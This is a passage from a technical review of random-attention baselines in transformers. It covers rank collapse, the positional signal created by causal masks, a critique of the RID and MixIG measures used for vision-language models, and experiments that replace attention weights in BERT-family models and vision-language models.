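R determines the typical size of these factors. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared weights in the matrix, which is about N · R, or exp(s²) for modest Gaussian scores. The singular value for the pattern that all tokens share stays close to 1 because every row sums to one. The squares of the other N − 1 add up to about exp(s²) − 1. With 1,000 tokens and s = 1, their typical size is √(1.72/1,000), or about 0.041. The difference between the first singular value and the rest is called the spectral gap.

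Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proved that this gap appears when the tokens are orthogonal with equal norm and the score variance is fixed. As the context length N grows, the largest singular value tends to 1 and the others shrink as 1/√N. Their proof treated the scores as independent. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, pointed out that scores computed from the same two random matrices are not independent, and derived the corrected distribution of the small singular values. This distribution extends to somewhat larger values, so the gap is narrower than *Mind the Gap* claimed, but the 1/√N scaling still holds.

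In practice, this leads to rank collapse, in which the outputs at different positions become increasingly alike. Suppose the values have an average cosine similarity of 0.1, with N = 1,000 and s = 1. Each output keeps the component the values share in full and shrinks their differences by a factor of about 20, so two outputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. A single layer is enough to cause this if the context is long. Nait Saada and colleagues call this rank collapse in width, to distinguish it from the collapse that builds up over many layers. They observed both kinds in untrained BERT-family models on real text.

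Their measure of collapse is the stable rank of the matrix of dot products between outputs, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It tends to 1 as the context grows, but a stable rank near 1 doesn't mean that the positions have become indistinguishable. If the values are orthogonal and equally long, again with N = 1,000 and s = 1, the stable rank is within about 1% of 1, yet two outputs have an average cosine similarity of only 0.37. One shared direction holds more of the squared length than any other single direction, but the others together still hold 63% of it.

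Complete collapse also stops attention from learning. If all the token vectors are identical, their values are identical too, so changing the attention weights cannot change the output. Noci and colleagues proved that the gradients of the query and key matrices are then zero. Large initial scores avoid this but cause entropy collapse, in which each query attends to only a few tokens, selected by chance at initialisation. When Giorlandino and Goldt trained a one-layer transformer from this state, its attention stayed concentrated and it failed to learn effectively.

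Hayase and colleagues simulated the extreme version, with 1,000 tokens and s = 50. The squared singular values closely matched a Poisson distribution with mean 1, as expected if each query picks one token at random and each squared singular value counts the queries that picked a given token. Under that distribution, about 37% of the tokens are never picked, so the layer passes on nothing from them.

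Nait Saada and colleagues propose subtracting 1/N from every weight. This removes the value mean from every output, leaving only the departure from it, and the stable rank then grows in proportion to the context length. The same subtraction could help interpret a randomisation experiment because it separates the average common to all draws from the part that changes with each draw, although that part is close to zero when the weights are almost uniform.

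### Random attention under a causal mask carries position

Under a causal mask, i replaces N in the variance formulas for the i-th token, as it did in the proof for the mean. With nearly uniform weights and i.i.d. values, the output covariance is about C/i. The expected output is μ_V at every position, but the variance falls from that of a single value at the first position to about a hundredth of that at the hundredth. The size of the fluctuations therefore depends on position, even though the weights are random and the model has no positional encoding.

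*Latent Positional Information* tested whether a classifier can use this. It fed random vectors into a frozen, randomly initialised language model without positional encoding and trained a small probe to predict each token's position out of 512. Always guessing the middle gives an average error of 128 positions. The probe's error was well below that and fell as the model got deeper.

The signal survives normalisation, which rescales every vector to a standard length, because the residual connection first adds the attention output to the token's own vector. This output is large relative to the token's own vector for early tokens and small for late ones, and rescaling the sum preserves that proportion. The signal does weaken later in the sequence. The variance halves between positions 1 and 2 but changes by only about 0.2% between positions 500 and 501, which makes late positions hard to tell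 apart.

The variance falls less with position when the scores are larger. The same paper also simulated initial weights ten times larger than usual, for which its formula gives a score variance of about 79, or s = 8.9. Under the random energy model, R should then be about 0.6 at position 512, so the variance would fall by only about 40% across the whole text, compared with a factor of 512 for uniform weights. In the simulation, the variance still fell with position but no longer followed the 1/i curve, which agrees with this prediction at least in direction.

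Without a mask, every query attends to all N tokens, and the variance is the same at every position. The paper gives this uniform variance as the reason BERT fails to train without positional encoding while GPT-style models can. In a trained GPT-style model without positional encoding, the lowest layer still followed the random pattern closely, but the higher layers departed from it.

Recovering word position from a causal language model with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to track position during training. The right baseline is the same architecture with random weights and the causal mask left in place. Removing the mask would also remove the positional information it provides, which would make the effect of training look larger than it is.

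## Random baselines for the role of attention in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. An image encoder produces a sequence of visual tokens, and a transformer decoder processes them with the question's tokens. Xi and colleagues randomised attention in these decoders to test their claim about the different roles of attention and feed-forward networks. Trained attention differed sharply from both their random baselines. But both baselines change the values as well as the attention weights, so the difference may have little to do with which tokens the model attends to.

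### The claim and the models

In this framework, an update to the residual stream can innovate or reconfigure. It innovates if it points in directions the token vectors did not already span, or changes how many directions they effectively use. It reconfigures if it redistributes information among the tokens without adding directions. In their summary for general readers, Xi and colleagues describe a clear division of labour, in which attention mainly reconfigures and feed-forward networks mainly innovate.

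The 15 models tested come from three families. Ten are versions of Qwen-2.5-VL (three sizes of the original and seven variants with different training), two are LLaVA-1.5 models, and three are LLaVA-NeXT models. All 15 showed the same pattern, but because so many share an architecture, this is weaker evidence of generality than agreement among 15 unrelated models would be.

The inputs were 1,000 randomly sampled questions. The main text describes a sample of this size from every benchmark in the study, while the appendix mentions only POPE, a set of 9,000 questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. If the appendix is right, the measurements cover only one simple kind of question.

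### RID, the measure of innovation

The residual stream is a matrix X with one row for each of the N tokens and one column for each of the H coordinates of a token vector. An update ΔX turns X into X′ = X + ΔX. Representation Information Discrepancy (RID) is the sum of two changes between X and X′.

The first change uses the effective rank, a smooth count of the directions that the tokens use. Divide each singular value of X by the sum of all the singular values to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

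eRank(X) = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 1 when all the token vectors lie along one line, and 50 when 50 singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The spectrum change is

|eRank(X′) − eRank(X)| / min(N, H)

The second change concerns the directions themselves. The row space of X contains every vector that one can make by scaling and adding its token vectors. The column space contains every pattern across tokens that one can make from its columns in the same way. If P_R and P_C are the projections onto these spaces, the support innovation is

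(‖(I − P_C)X′‖ + ‖X′(I − P_R)‖) / (2‖X′‖)

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator measures how much of X′ falls outside the spaces that X already occupied. Both changes lie between 0 and 1, so RID lies between 0 and 2.

One of the two terms in the numerator often vanishes. If an input has fewer tokens than coordinates, and no token vector is a combination of the others, the column space includes every possible pattern across tokens. Only the row-space term remains. X lies entirely in its own row space, so this term depends on the update alone:

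support innovation = ‖part of ΔX outside the row space of X‖ / (2‖X′‖)

Support innovation cannot exceed 0.5, and it also depends on the length of the update. If an update is a tenth as long as X′, its support innovation is at most 0.05, whatever its direction.

### MixIG, the measure of reconfiguration

Mixing Information Gain, or MixIG, starts from the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens, including each token with itself. Adding 1 and halving turns each similarity into a number between 0 and 1. Dividing the numbers for token t by their total gives positive shares P_tj that sum to one. The token mixing entropy is the average over all tokens t of

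−Σⱼ P_tj ln P_tj

and MixIG is this entropy after the update minus the entropy before it. Xi and colleagues interpret a higher entropy as broader interaction among tokens. The calculation uses only the directions of the token vectors, not the attention weights.

### The two baselines and the result

For the first baseline, Gaussian noise replaced the output of the attention layer. For the second, random numbers replaced the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Xi and colleagues then averaged both measures:

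| Update | RID | MixIG |
|---|---|---|
| Output noise | 0.61 | −0.80 |
| Random QKV | 0.44 | −0.50 |
| Trained attention | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Trained feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The RID of trained attention is about as low as the study can resolve. Xi and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.062, the RID they computed between a layer's inputs with and without rotary encoding.

They conclude from the baselines that the measures can detect an unstructured update, because the noise has high RID and negative MixIG. They therefore attribute the low RID and positive MixIG of trained attention to a learned, structured update and not to an artefact of the measures.

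The table doesn't report the spread across random draws, so readers can't use it to calculate the kind of p-value that *Dead Salmons* proposed. This is probably a minor problem because the gaps are so wide, and what the baselines removed matters more.

### What was random

The experiment used random weight matrices, whereas Theorem F.3, which the main text cites to justify matching means, assumes separately drawn queries, keys and values. This difference affects how many directions the values use. Measurements in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) show that queries, keys and values have a low stable rank in every attention layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Independent Gaussian values would spread over far more directions, with a stable rank of about 69 out of a possible 128 for 1,000 tokens and 128 coordinates. A random W_V would preserve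 more of the original structure, because a linear map cannot increase the rank of its input.

Neither the experiment's description nor the theorem mentions the output projection W_O. If the learned W_O stayed in place, the random values still passed through a trained matrix before reaching the residual stream, which could partly explain why random QKV has a lower RID than output noise. If W_O was random too, the baseline removed everything the layer had learned.

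Xi and colleagues also only partly explain how they matched moments. The output noise matched the "empirical moments" of the trained attention update, presumably its mean and variance. If so, the noise was about as long as the trained update, and length cannot explain the gap between 0.61 and 0.06. For random QKV, they mention only a matched mean in the main text. In the theorem, the random queries, keys and values also have the variances of the originals, but this does not fix the length of the output, which also depends on how many tokens share the attention. Xi and colleagues don't report the effective number of tokens, so the random heads could have been averaging over hundreds of tokens or attending to only one or two.

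### Noise has a high RID almost by construction

Isotropic noise has the same expected squared length in each of the H directions of the residual stream. A subspace of dimension r contains r of these directions, so the expected share of the noise's squared length outside it is

1 − r/H

With 400 tokens and 4,000 coordinates, the row space has at most 400 dimensions, so at least 90% of the noise's squared length falls outside it. Any model with these dimensions, trained or untrained, would give this result.

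The spectrum change can be even more sensitive to noise. Suppose all 400 token vectors lie along one line, so the effective rank is 1, and add isotropic noise a tenth as long as X. The noise accounts for only about 1% of the total squared length, but it spreads over 400 singular values. If the original singular value is 1, these are about 0.005 each and sum to about 2. The effective rank rises from 1 to about 100, which gives a spectrum change of about 0.25. The support innovation is about 0.10, so RID is about 0.35.

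Real token vectors aren't all parallel, but the reported value of 0.61 also suggests a large change in the spectrum. If X has full rank, the support innovation is at most 0.5, so at least 0.11 must come from the change in effective rank.

Output noise is a reasonable positive control for RID, since it confirms that the measure responds to an update with no structure. But it is a poor null model for the claim that attention learned to preserve the subspace, because nearly any update that follows the structure of its input would have a lower RID than isotropic noise. A stricter null would match the full covariance of the trained updates. Such noise would be concentrated in the same directions as the trained updates but carry no information about the particular image or question.

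Noise has the highest RID in the table, yet it contains no information about the input. A high RID therefore can't by itself support the other half of the claim, that feed-forward networks add new semantic content. Xi and colleagues didn't test a feed-forward network with random weights. The output of such a network would probably also fall outside the row space, because its nonlinear units can produce vectors that aren't linear combinations of the inputs.

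The length of the updates may account for part of the difference between the two trained modules. The RID of the feed-forward network is 3.5 times that of attention. If both updates were short and had the same share outside the row space, a feed-forward update 3.5 times as long as the attention update would produce this ratio in the support innovation. Comparing the modules requires either the lengths of the updates or a version of RID that adjusts for them.

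### The attention weights cannot add directions

If we ignore the value and output matrices, a head's output for each token is a weighted average of the token vectors, which are the rows of X. In matrix form, the output is AX, and its rows lie in the row space of X for any mixing matrix A, whether the weights are learned, random or uniform.

A real head also applies W_V and W_O, so its output is AXM, where M is the product of the two. The normalisation before the layer rescales each token vector, which doesn't affect the row space, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which can count as part of M. If the update leaves the row space, it does so because of M. The attention weights can change the length of the part outside the row space, but they can't produce one if M keeps every token vector inside.

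The two parts of a head can affect RID differently. In a small example, two tokens have vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so their row space is the plane of the first two coordinates. M either copies each vector or moves its first coordinate to the third place.

| Attention weights | RID if M copies | RID if M moves the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.00 | 0.22 |
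| Each token attends equally to both | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Changing M raises RID by at least 0.16, while changing the weights changes it by at most 0.06. The 0.06 comes from the change in the spectrum, because averaging makes the two tokens more alike and lowers the effective rank from 2 to 1.89.

A derivation in *LimiX-2M* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, applies the same reasoning to several heads. The input vectors differ along only two directions, so each head's values lie in a plane. Because the attention weights sum to one, the head's result stays in that plane whatever the weights are. The output projection can then orient each head's plane differently, so a layer with 12 heads can write in up to 24 directions. The value and output matrices supply all the additional directions.

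Evidence from trained language models also points to these matrices. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million vectors for each type of activation and computed the same effective rank that RID uses. It was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover over 99% of the performance lost by zeroing that output. The same recovery for feed-forward outputs required 95.3% of their dimensions.

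To find the cause, Wang and colleagues split the variance of the attention output in each direction into two factors: how much the heads' combined results vary, and how much W_O stretches or shrinks that variation. W_O compressed the output into fewer dimensions than the heads' results occupied. They suggest this happens because different heads write into overlapping subspaces.

Wang and colleagues' result shows that learned matrices after the softmax strongly shape where attention can write, but it doesn't test RID directly. They measured dimensions across a whole dataset of text, while RID uses the row space of one input, and an update with few dimensions could still point outside that space. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the part of a head after the softmax the opaque half, because the attention weights are easy to plot while the values are dense vectors with no obvious meaning.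 A low RID seems to largely reflect this opaque half.

The argument depends on inputs with fewer tokens than coordinates. When tokens outnumber coordinates and X has full rank, the row space includes every possible vector, so the row-space term is zero. The column-space term remains, but the roles switch, because the attention weights can add a pattern across tokens and M can't. A high-resolution image can produce thousands of tokens, so an average over models may combine both cases.

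### Random queries and keys with learned values

Trained attention has learned queries, keys and values, and random QKV has none of them. The design leaves two combinations untested.

| | Learned value and output matrices | Random value matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Learned queries and keys | RID 0.06, MixIG 0.61 | Not tested |
| Random queries and keys | Not tested | RID 0.44, MixIG −0.50 |

The more informative of the two is random queries and keys with learned value and output matrices. If RID stayed near 0.06 and MixIG stayed positive, the profile of trained attention would not depend on which tokens the heads had learned to select. If both measures moved towards the random-QKV baseline, learned selection would be necessary for the profile. The reverse combination, learned queries and keys with random values, would test whether learned selection is sufficient.

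The subspace argument suggests that the first outcome is more likely for the support innovation. It is weaker evidence about the spectrum change, which does depend on the weights. Nearly uniform attention adds almost the same vector to every token, which could lower the effective rank considerably if the vector is long.

Switching off rotary encoding directly changes the attention scores but leaves every learned matrix in place, and the resulting layer inputs differed by only the tolerance of 0.062. This is only a hint, because it compares two versions of the residual stream rather than the stream before and after one layer, and because removing positions disturbs the scores less than randomising them would.

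*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads learn to resolve ambiguous words, includes an intervention of the required kind. The researchers changed only W_Q and W_K in two heads. In one condition they set both matrices to zero, which makes every score zero and the weights uniform if the model adds no biases or positional penalties. In the other they restored both matrices to their values from the first training checkpoint, so the head still attended to tokens but without what it had later learned. For each target head they also chose a control head from the same layer that was less involved in the task. Applying either condition to every head of a vision-language model would supply the missing row of the table.

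The experiment would need to control for the length of the update vector. Random weights remove attention sinks, which can make the update longer, and a longer update can have a higher RID even if its direction is no more novel. Rescaling each randomised update to the length of the trained one would remove this effect. Repeating the test with small and large score variances would distinguish the effect of averaging over many tokens from that of picking a few arbitrary ones.

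Such a result would not refute the claim that attention layers preserve the subspace, because W_V and W_O are part of the layer. Xi and colleagues themselves attribute the random-QKV result to the matrices, saying that untrained linear transformations disturb the feature space. Such a result would also fit their benchmark experiments, in which models often performed as well with replaced scores. But it would undermine any reading of the 0.06 as evidence that the attention weights are well chosen.

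### The MixIG values do not follow from the printed formula

If attention combines information across tokens, one might expect mutually orthogonal tokens to have a low mixing entropy, because they have nothing in common. The formula gives them nearly the highest possible value. Each token has a cosine of 1 with itself and 0 with the others, which the conversion turns into 1 and 1/2. These numbers add up to (N + 1)/2, so a token's share for itself is 2/(N + 1) and its share for each other token is 1/(N + 1). The entropy is

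ln(N + 1) − 2 ln 2 / (N + 1)

while the maximum is ln N. For 400 tokens the two differ by about 0.001.

| Arrangement of 400 tokens | Mixing entropy | Distance below the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 5.991 | 0 |
| All orthogonal | 5.991 | 0.001 |
| Cosines with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.3 | about 5.96 | about 0.03 |
| Two equal groups pointing in opposite directions | 5.298 | 0.693 |

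The measure therefore barely distinguishes tokens that have merged completely from tokens that share nothing.

The last row of the table is also the lowest possible mixing entropy. No converted similarity exceeds 1, so the entropy for token t is at least the logarithm of the sum of its converted similarities. That sum is N(1 + y_t)/2, where y_t is the dot product of the token's direction with the average direction m. The mixing entropy is therefore at least ln(N/2) plus the average of ln(1 + y_t). The y_t lie between −|m| and |m|, and their average is |m|². Because the logarithm is concave, the average of ln(1 + y_t) is smallest when every y_t is either −|m| or |m|. Even then it is not negative, so the mixing entropy is at least ln(N/2).

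The mixing entropy thus lies between ln N − ln 2 and ln N. MixIG is the difference between two such entropies, so it and any average of it lie between −0.693 and 0.693. The reported −0.80 for output noise is outside this range.

Base-2 logarithms would widen the range to between −1 and 1, which includes −0.80. But a value of −0.80 would require the tokens to end up close to the last arrangement in the table, with two groups pointing in opposite directions. Independent noise instead pushes the cosines towards zero, where the entropy is almost at its maximum, so by the printed formula output noise should have a MixIG near zero or slightly above it. The 0.61 for trained attention is also within the range, but it would require the tokens to be nearly in two opposed groups before an average update, which seems implausible for a typical photograph and question.

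The appendix does not resolve the discrepancy. Its notation table defines MixIG as the same simple difference, and no normalisation appears elsewhere. Dividing by ln N, a common way to normalise an entropy, would make the values smaller. The paper links to its code, which may include a step missing from the text. That step could be a sharp softmax over the similarities in place of the linear conversion, though this is only a guess from the signs in the table. Orthogonal tokens would then put nearly all their weight on themselves and have an entropy close to zero, so noise would lower the entropy and attention could raise it, as in the table.

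Even a repaired measure of this kind would leave the inference in doubt. If the measure rises as tokens become more alike, independent noise in the output will usually lower it, whatever attention has learned, and averaging will usually raise it, because tokens that receive similar mixtures become more similar. Random attention weights with learned values could then also have a positive MixIG.

The Random QKV result is harder to explain. Random attention with the small initial weights typical of language models should make tokens more alike, yet the reported MixIG is −0.50. The random heads may have had large attention scores and attended to different tokens for different queries.

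### Attention around the relevant object

Xi and colleagues also asked whether attention between image patches involves the object in the question. They drew an arrow between two patches wherever the attention weight, averaged over heads, was at least 0.1. They then computed the share of arrows that started or ended at a patch overlapping the object's bounding box. This share averaged 13.1% in 100 correctly answered cases and 4.2% in 100 incorrect ones. They concluded that the models misallocate their visual attention.

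This comparison has no random baseline, and the size of the object could produce the same gap. If marked patches make up a fraction f of the image and the arrows connect patches at random, the expected share is

1 − (1 − f)²

An object that covers 7% of the patches gives 13.5%, and one that covers 2% gives 4.0%. Random arrows would therefore reproduce both figures if the objects in the correct cases were about three times as large as those in the incorrect cases, and larger objects are presumably easier to recognise. Questions about absent objects are another complication because those objects have no bounding box.

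Shuffling the arrows within each image would be a suitable null because it preserves the object's size and the number of arrows. If the gap between correct and incorrect answers remained after subtracting the shuffled share, that would be evidence that the models attend to the wrong places when they fail.

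## Replacing the attention weights of trained models

Score replacement keeps a trained model's values and changes only the weights each head uses to average them. Unlike the random-QKV baseline, it isolates the effect of which tokens each head attends to. Performance often drops surprisingly little, but the drop varies widely with the task, the heads changed and the pattern that replaces their weights.

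### Constant averages in BERT and its successors

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three families of language model that have no causal mask. For each head, they averaged the attention weights over D texts, entry by entry:

C = (A₁ + … + A_D) / D

They then used C for every input, so the fifth token, for example, gives the third token the same weight in every sentence. The values still depend on the sentence, so the model still mixes information between tokens, but in fixed proportions.

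These constants retain much of what the heads learned. In about 90% of them, each token attends mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on special tokens that mark the start or end of a text. Hassid and colleagues moved the end marker to a fixed position so that the average could capture attention to it. The intervention is therefore milder than random attention, because it removes a head's response to the input but keeps its average pattern.

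To measure the damage, they froze each model and trained a small classifier on the token vectors from all its layers, for six English tasks. Replacing every head lowered the results by 8% on average, relative to the original models. For RoBERTa-base, they also tried constants that need no data:

| Attention weights | Grammaticality | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Inference | Names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
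| Original | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Average over texts | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fixed decline with distance | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Each token attends to itself | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| No attention | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

In the bottom row, the model without attention still gets 0.87 on parts of speech and 0.80 on paraphrases, so attention has little to add on these tasks. For paraphrases, some models with constant weights barely beat a classifier that always gives the more common answer. Including such tasks lowers the average loss to 8%. On grammaticality, which depends on how the words of a particular sentence fit together, the score fell by a third.

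In name recognition, the score rises from 0.57 without attention to 0.77 with a fixed preference for nearby tokens and 0.89 with the learned average weights, close to the original 0.92. Most of what attention does for this task is therefore the same in every sentence. Anyone who explains a name label by a high weight on one word should check whether the head gives that position a high weight regardless of the sentence.

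Hassid and colleagues also found that half of a model's heads could use constant attention weights, which don't depend on the input, with almost no loss in performance and occasionally a gain. To choose the heads, they learned how much to mix each head's original weights with the constant ones while training the classifier, then replaced the heads that relied least on their original weights. On the inference task, performance was worse when they replaced heads at random, and worst when they replaced the heads that relied most on their original weights.

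Models that originally performed better lost more performance when their attention weights were replaced with constants. Averaged over the six tasks, RoBERTa-large originally scored 0.83 and RoBERTa-base 0.81, but both scored 0.75 with constant weights. The trend held across the six models tested, though this is a small sample from only three families.

The damage was also greater when the models predicted masked words, the task they were trained on. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1 to 1.5 from about 2. Hassid and colleagues suggest that models specialised in a task adapt badly to any change in it. In support, they cite ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task and whose error rose by only 0.44. However, ELECTRA's error started at 3.51, roughly the level that the worst-affected of the other models reached, so it had less room to rise. It seems at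 least as likely that predicting a missing word requires more information from the particular sentence than classification does.

### Encoder maps, patch complexity and noise

Xi and colleagues replaced the attention scores in vision-language models with a single pattern per input, shared by all the selected heads and layers, and kept the causal mask. They tried three patterns. The first was the attention map from the last layer of the image encoder, averaged over blocks of patches if the decoder merges them. The second was the visual complexity of each patch, calculated as the variance of its grey levels plus the average difference between neighbouring pixels. The third was Gaussian noise.

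These are the noise results for Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points. The last column gives the standard error of the difference, calculated from the benchmark sizes as if the two versions had answered separate samples of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Original | Noise | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 9,000 | 86.54 | 87.51 | +0.97 | 0.50 |
| RealWorldQA | 765 | 65.75 | 66.54 | +0.79 | 2.42 |
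| 3DSRBench | 1,500 | 55.63 | 56.56 | +0.93 | 1.81 |
| MMMU | 900 | 51.77 | 51.76 | −0.01 | 2.36 |
| VMC-Bench | 9,018 | 74.34 | 74.76 | +0.42 | 0.65 |
| HallusionBench | 1,129 | 69.19 | 70.35 | +1.16 | 1.93 |
| MathVista | 1,000 | 63.3 | 62.9 | −0.4 | 2.16 |

No difference reaches two standard errors. The gain on RealWorldQA amounts to six questions, and the loss on MathVista to four.

This calculation overstates the uncertainty, because both versions answered the same questions and many of their errors presumably coincide. For paired answers, the standard error is approximately √(d/n), where n is the number of questions and d is the share that exactly one version answered correctly. Xi and colleagues don't report d. If it were 5%, the standard error on POPE would be 0.24 points and the gain would be four times that. The other six differences would still be within two standard errors. The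 POPE gain is therefore probably more than sampling error, although POPE has several questions about each photograph, so its 9,000 questions are less informative than 9,000 independent ones.

The wider pattern also suggests a small real effect. Noise raised 24 of the 28 results across four models and seven benchmarks, with an average change of +0.8 points. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had both the largest gain, 2.36 points on RealWorldQA, and the largest loss, 0.52 points on MMMU.

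Some of this advantage must come from selection. Xi and colleagues chose the layers and heads by comparing settings on VMC-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks they report. VMC-Bench draws on 20 datasets, including RealWorldQA, MMMU and MathVista. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they tried nine ranges of layers and kept the one that scored highest. If the nine settings had no real effect and their errors were independent, the best would still beat the original by about 1.5 standard errors on average. They also report only one figure per setting, with no spread over noise draws. Choosing the setting on one set of questions and testing it on another, with several draws of noise, would distinguish a real gain from a lucky setting.

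### What the noise probably did to the weights

The effect of Gaussian scores depends on their variance, which Xi and colleagues don't state. They say only that they sampled a Gaussian tensor of the same shape as the scores. If they used the usual default, a standard deviation of 1, the effective number of tokens would be about 368 out of 1,000, and each head would output roughly the plain average of its learned values.

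When a model performs well under such noise, near-uniform averaging is enough in those heads for those tasks, because the average still carries information. If the value vectors of many patches contain signs of a dog, their mean probably does too, and a later layer can use it to detect the dog. The model may therefore need the replaced heads, even though it doesn't need them to weight particular tokens. Setting their outputs to zero would test this, as in the bottom row of the RoBERTa table.

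The other two patterns may have been nearly uniform as well. An encoder's attention map already consists of weights between 0 and 1, and using them in place of scores passes them through a second softmax. Suppose the encoder puts a weight of 0.4 on one of 1,000 patches and spreads the rest evenly. The second softmax would reduce that patch's weight from 400 times the average to about 1.5 times. The patch-complexity pattern would also be fairly flat if grey levels ran from 0 to 1, but if they ran from 0 to 255, the variances could be in the thousands and one patch would get almost all the weight.

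Xi and colleagues don't mention any rescaling that would prevent this, and they say the mask still applies after the replacement, which suggests that they intervened before the softmax. Near-uniform weights would explain why three such different patterns gave similar results. On POPE, for example, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B got 87.62 with encoder maps, 87.73 with patch complexity and 87.51 with noise. One exception is LLaVA-1.5-7B on RealWorldQA, where patch complexity beat noise by 3.3 points, or 25 questions, so the content of the pattern may have mattered.

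Repeating the experiment with larger noise would settle much of this. With a standard deviation of 7 or 8, each query would attend to about two arbitrary tokens out of 1,000. If accuracy still held, the heads' outputs would be redundant too, not only their choice of tokens. A drop in accuracy could also come from spoofing.

### Which layers and heads tolerate it

The main results come from replacing the attention weights of a minority of heads. Xi and colleagues ranked the heads in each layer by how much attention went from the last token to anything other than the image, and replaced only those in one band of the ranking. The figures for Qwen-2.5-VL-7B match the band from 30% to 60% in layers 1 to 27, which is about 29% of all its heads. The matching settings cover about 11% of heads for LLaVA-1.5-7B and about 7.5% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

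The ablations show what happens in other bands. These are averages on VMC-Bench, and the ranking starts with the heads that attend most to text:

| Heads replaced | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, layers 1–27 | LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 18–23 | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, layers 21–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 48.7 | 66.8 |
| 0–30% | 70.4 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| 30–60% | 74.8 | 49.9 | 67.8 |
| 60–90% | 74.1 | 48.9 | 67.8 |
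| 20–80% | 73.9 | 50.7 | 66.3 |
| All | 71.0 | 47.1 | 30.1 |

Replacing every head in just seven layers of LLaVA-OneVision cut its accuracy by more than half. Early layers are sensitive too. In LLaVA-1.5, replacing the weights in layers 2 to 7 lowered the average from 48.7 to 36.3, and extending the replacement to layer 13 lowered it to 30.5. Similarly, *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) found that most ways of reweighting attention left Qwen 2.5 near its original accuracy on a counting task, but that aggressive changes in the early layers caused severe failures.

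In the Qwen column, the model lost just 3.4 points and still answered about 69% of questions on scanned documents, even with noise in every head of layers 1 to 27, which leaves only layer 0 untouched. If the noise had replaced all attention to text, the model should have had great difficulty reading the question. The replacement may have covered only attention between image tokens. An encoder map can cover only that, since the encoder doesn't receive the question. But the same restriction would make the collapse of LLaVA-OneVision hard to explain, and Xi and colleagues attribute the damage in the 0–30% band to disrupted text representations. The replacement may have affected different tokens in different architectures.

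If the noise did cover only image-to-image attention, a simple explanation for its harmlessness is that the image encoder has already combined information across patches, and the question's tokens can still select the relevant patches with their learned weights. *D-Attn* (Kuo, 2025) describes a vision-language model in which each image token in the decoder attends to itself but to no other image token, without loss of performance. Kuo proposes this as a change of architecture, so it is only indirect evidence about models trained with ordinary attention, but it suggests that experimenters should replace image-to-image and text-to-image attention separately.

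### Redundancy, misallocation or an easy test

Xi and colleagues conclude that much of the computation of visual attention is redundant and that the models direct it to the wrong places. In their summary for general readers, they write more cautiously that models "may" devote substantial computation to redundant attention. Replacing the learned scores should change nothing if they are redundant, but should improve results if they direct attention to the wrong places. An average gain of 0.8 points after selection is better evidence for redundancy in the chosen heads than for harm from their learned scores.

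Other work offers mixed support for misallocation. *RAVE* (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a learned correction to the attention scores for image tokens and improved benchmark results, so the original allocation was apparently not the best available. However, *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that in the middle and late layers, objects that a model invents receive as much visual attention as real objects. Too little attention to the image can't explain those errors, though attention to the wrong part of it could.

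The losses may also be small because other heads compensate for the replaced ones. In LLaVA-OneVision, replacing the 0–30% band lowered the score by 19.5 points, and replacing each of the next two bands on its own raised it by about 1 point. These effects add up to a loss of about 17.5 points, but replacing all the heads lowered the score by 36.7. Heads in one band may be able to take over the work of heads in another, so each band looks dispensable when tested alone. The last tenth of the ranking was never tested separately and could also account for the gap. In Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, the separate effects add up to a loss of 3.9 points, close to the 3.4 observed for all heads, so that model shows no sign of compensation.

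The number of replaced heads is also weak evidence of whether a few heads are indispensable. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports that masking the image attention of 400 random heads barely affected a model's answers, while masking the image attention of a deliberately chosen set affected them more.

The choice of task may matter most. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) switched off the attention heads that contributed most to vision and had another model judge the output:

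| Vision heads removed | Correct answers to questions | Accurate captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 83% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 72% | 78% |
| 20 | 68% | 66% |

The captions show that the 20 heads were not redundant, although the question results alone would suggest that they were. A question narrows down the possible answers and often hints at the likely one, while the model has to name what is in the picture to write a caption. With 50 heads removed, the model relied heavily on generic phrases in its captions.

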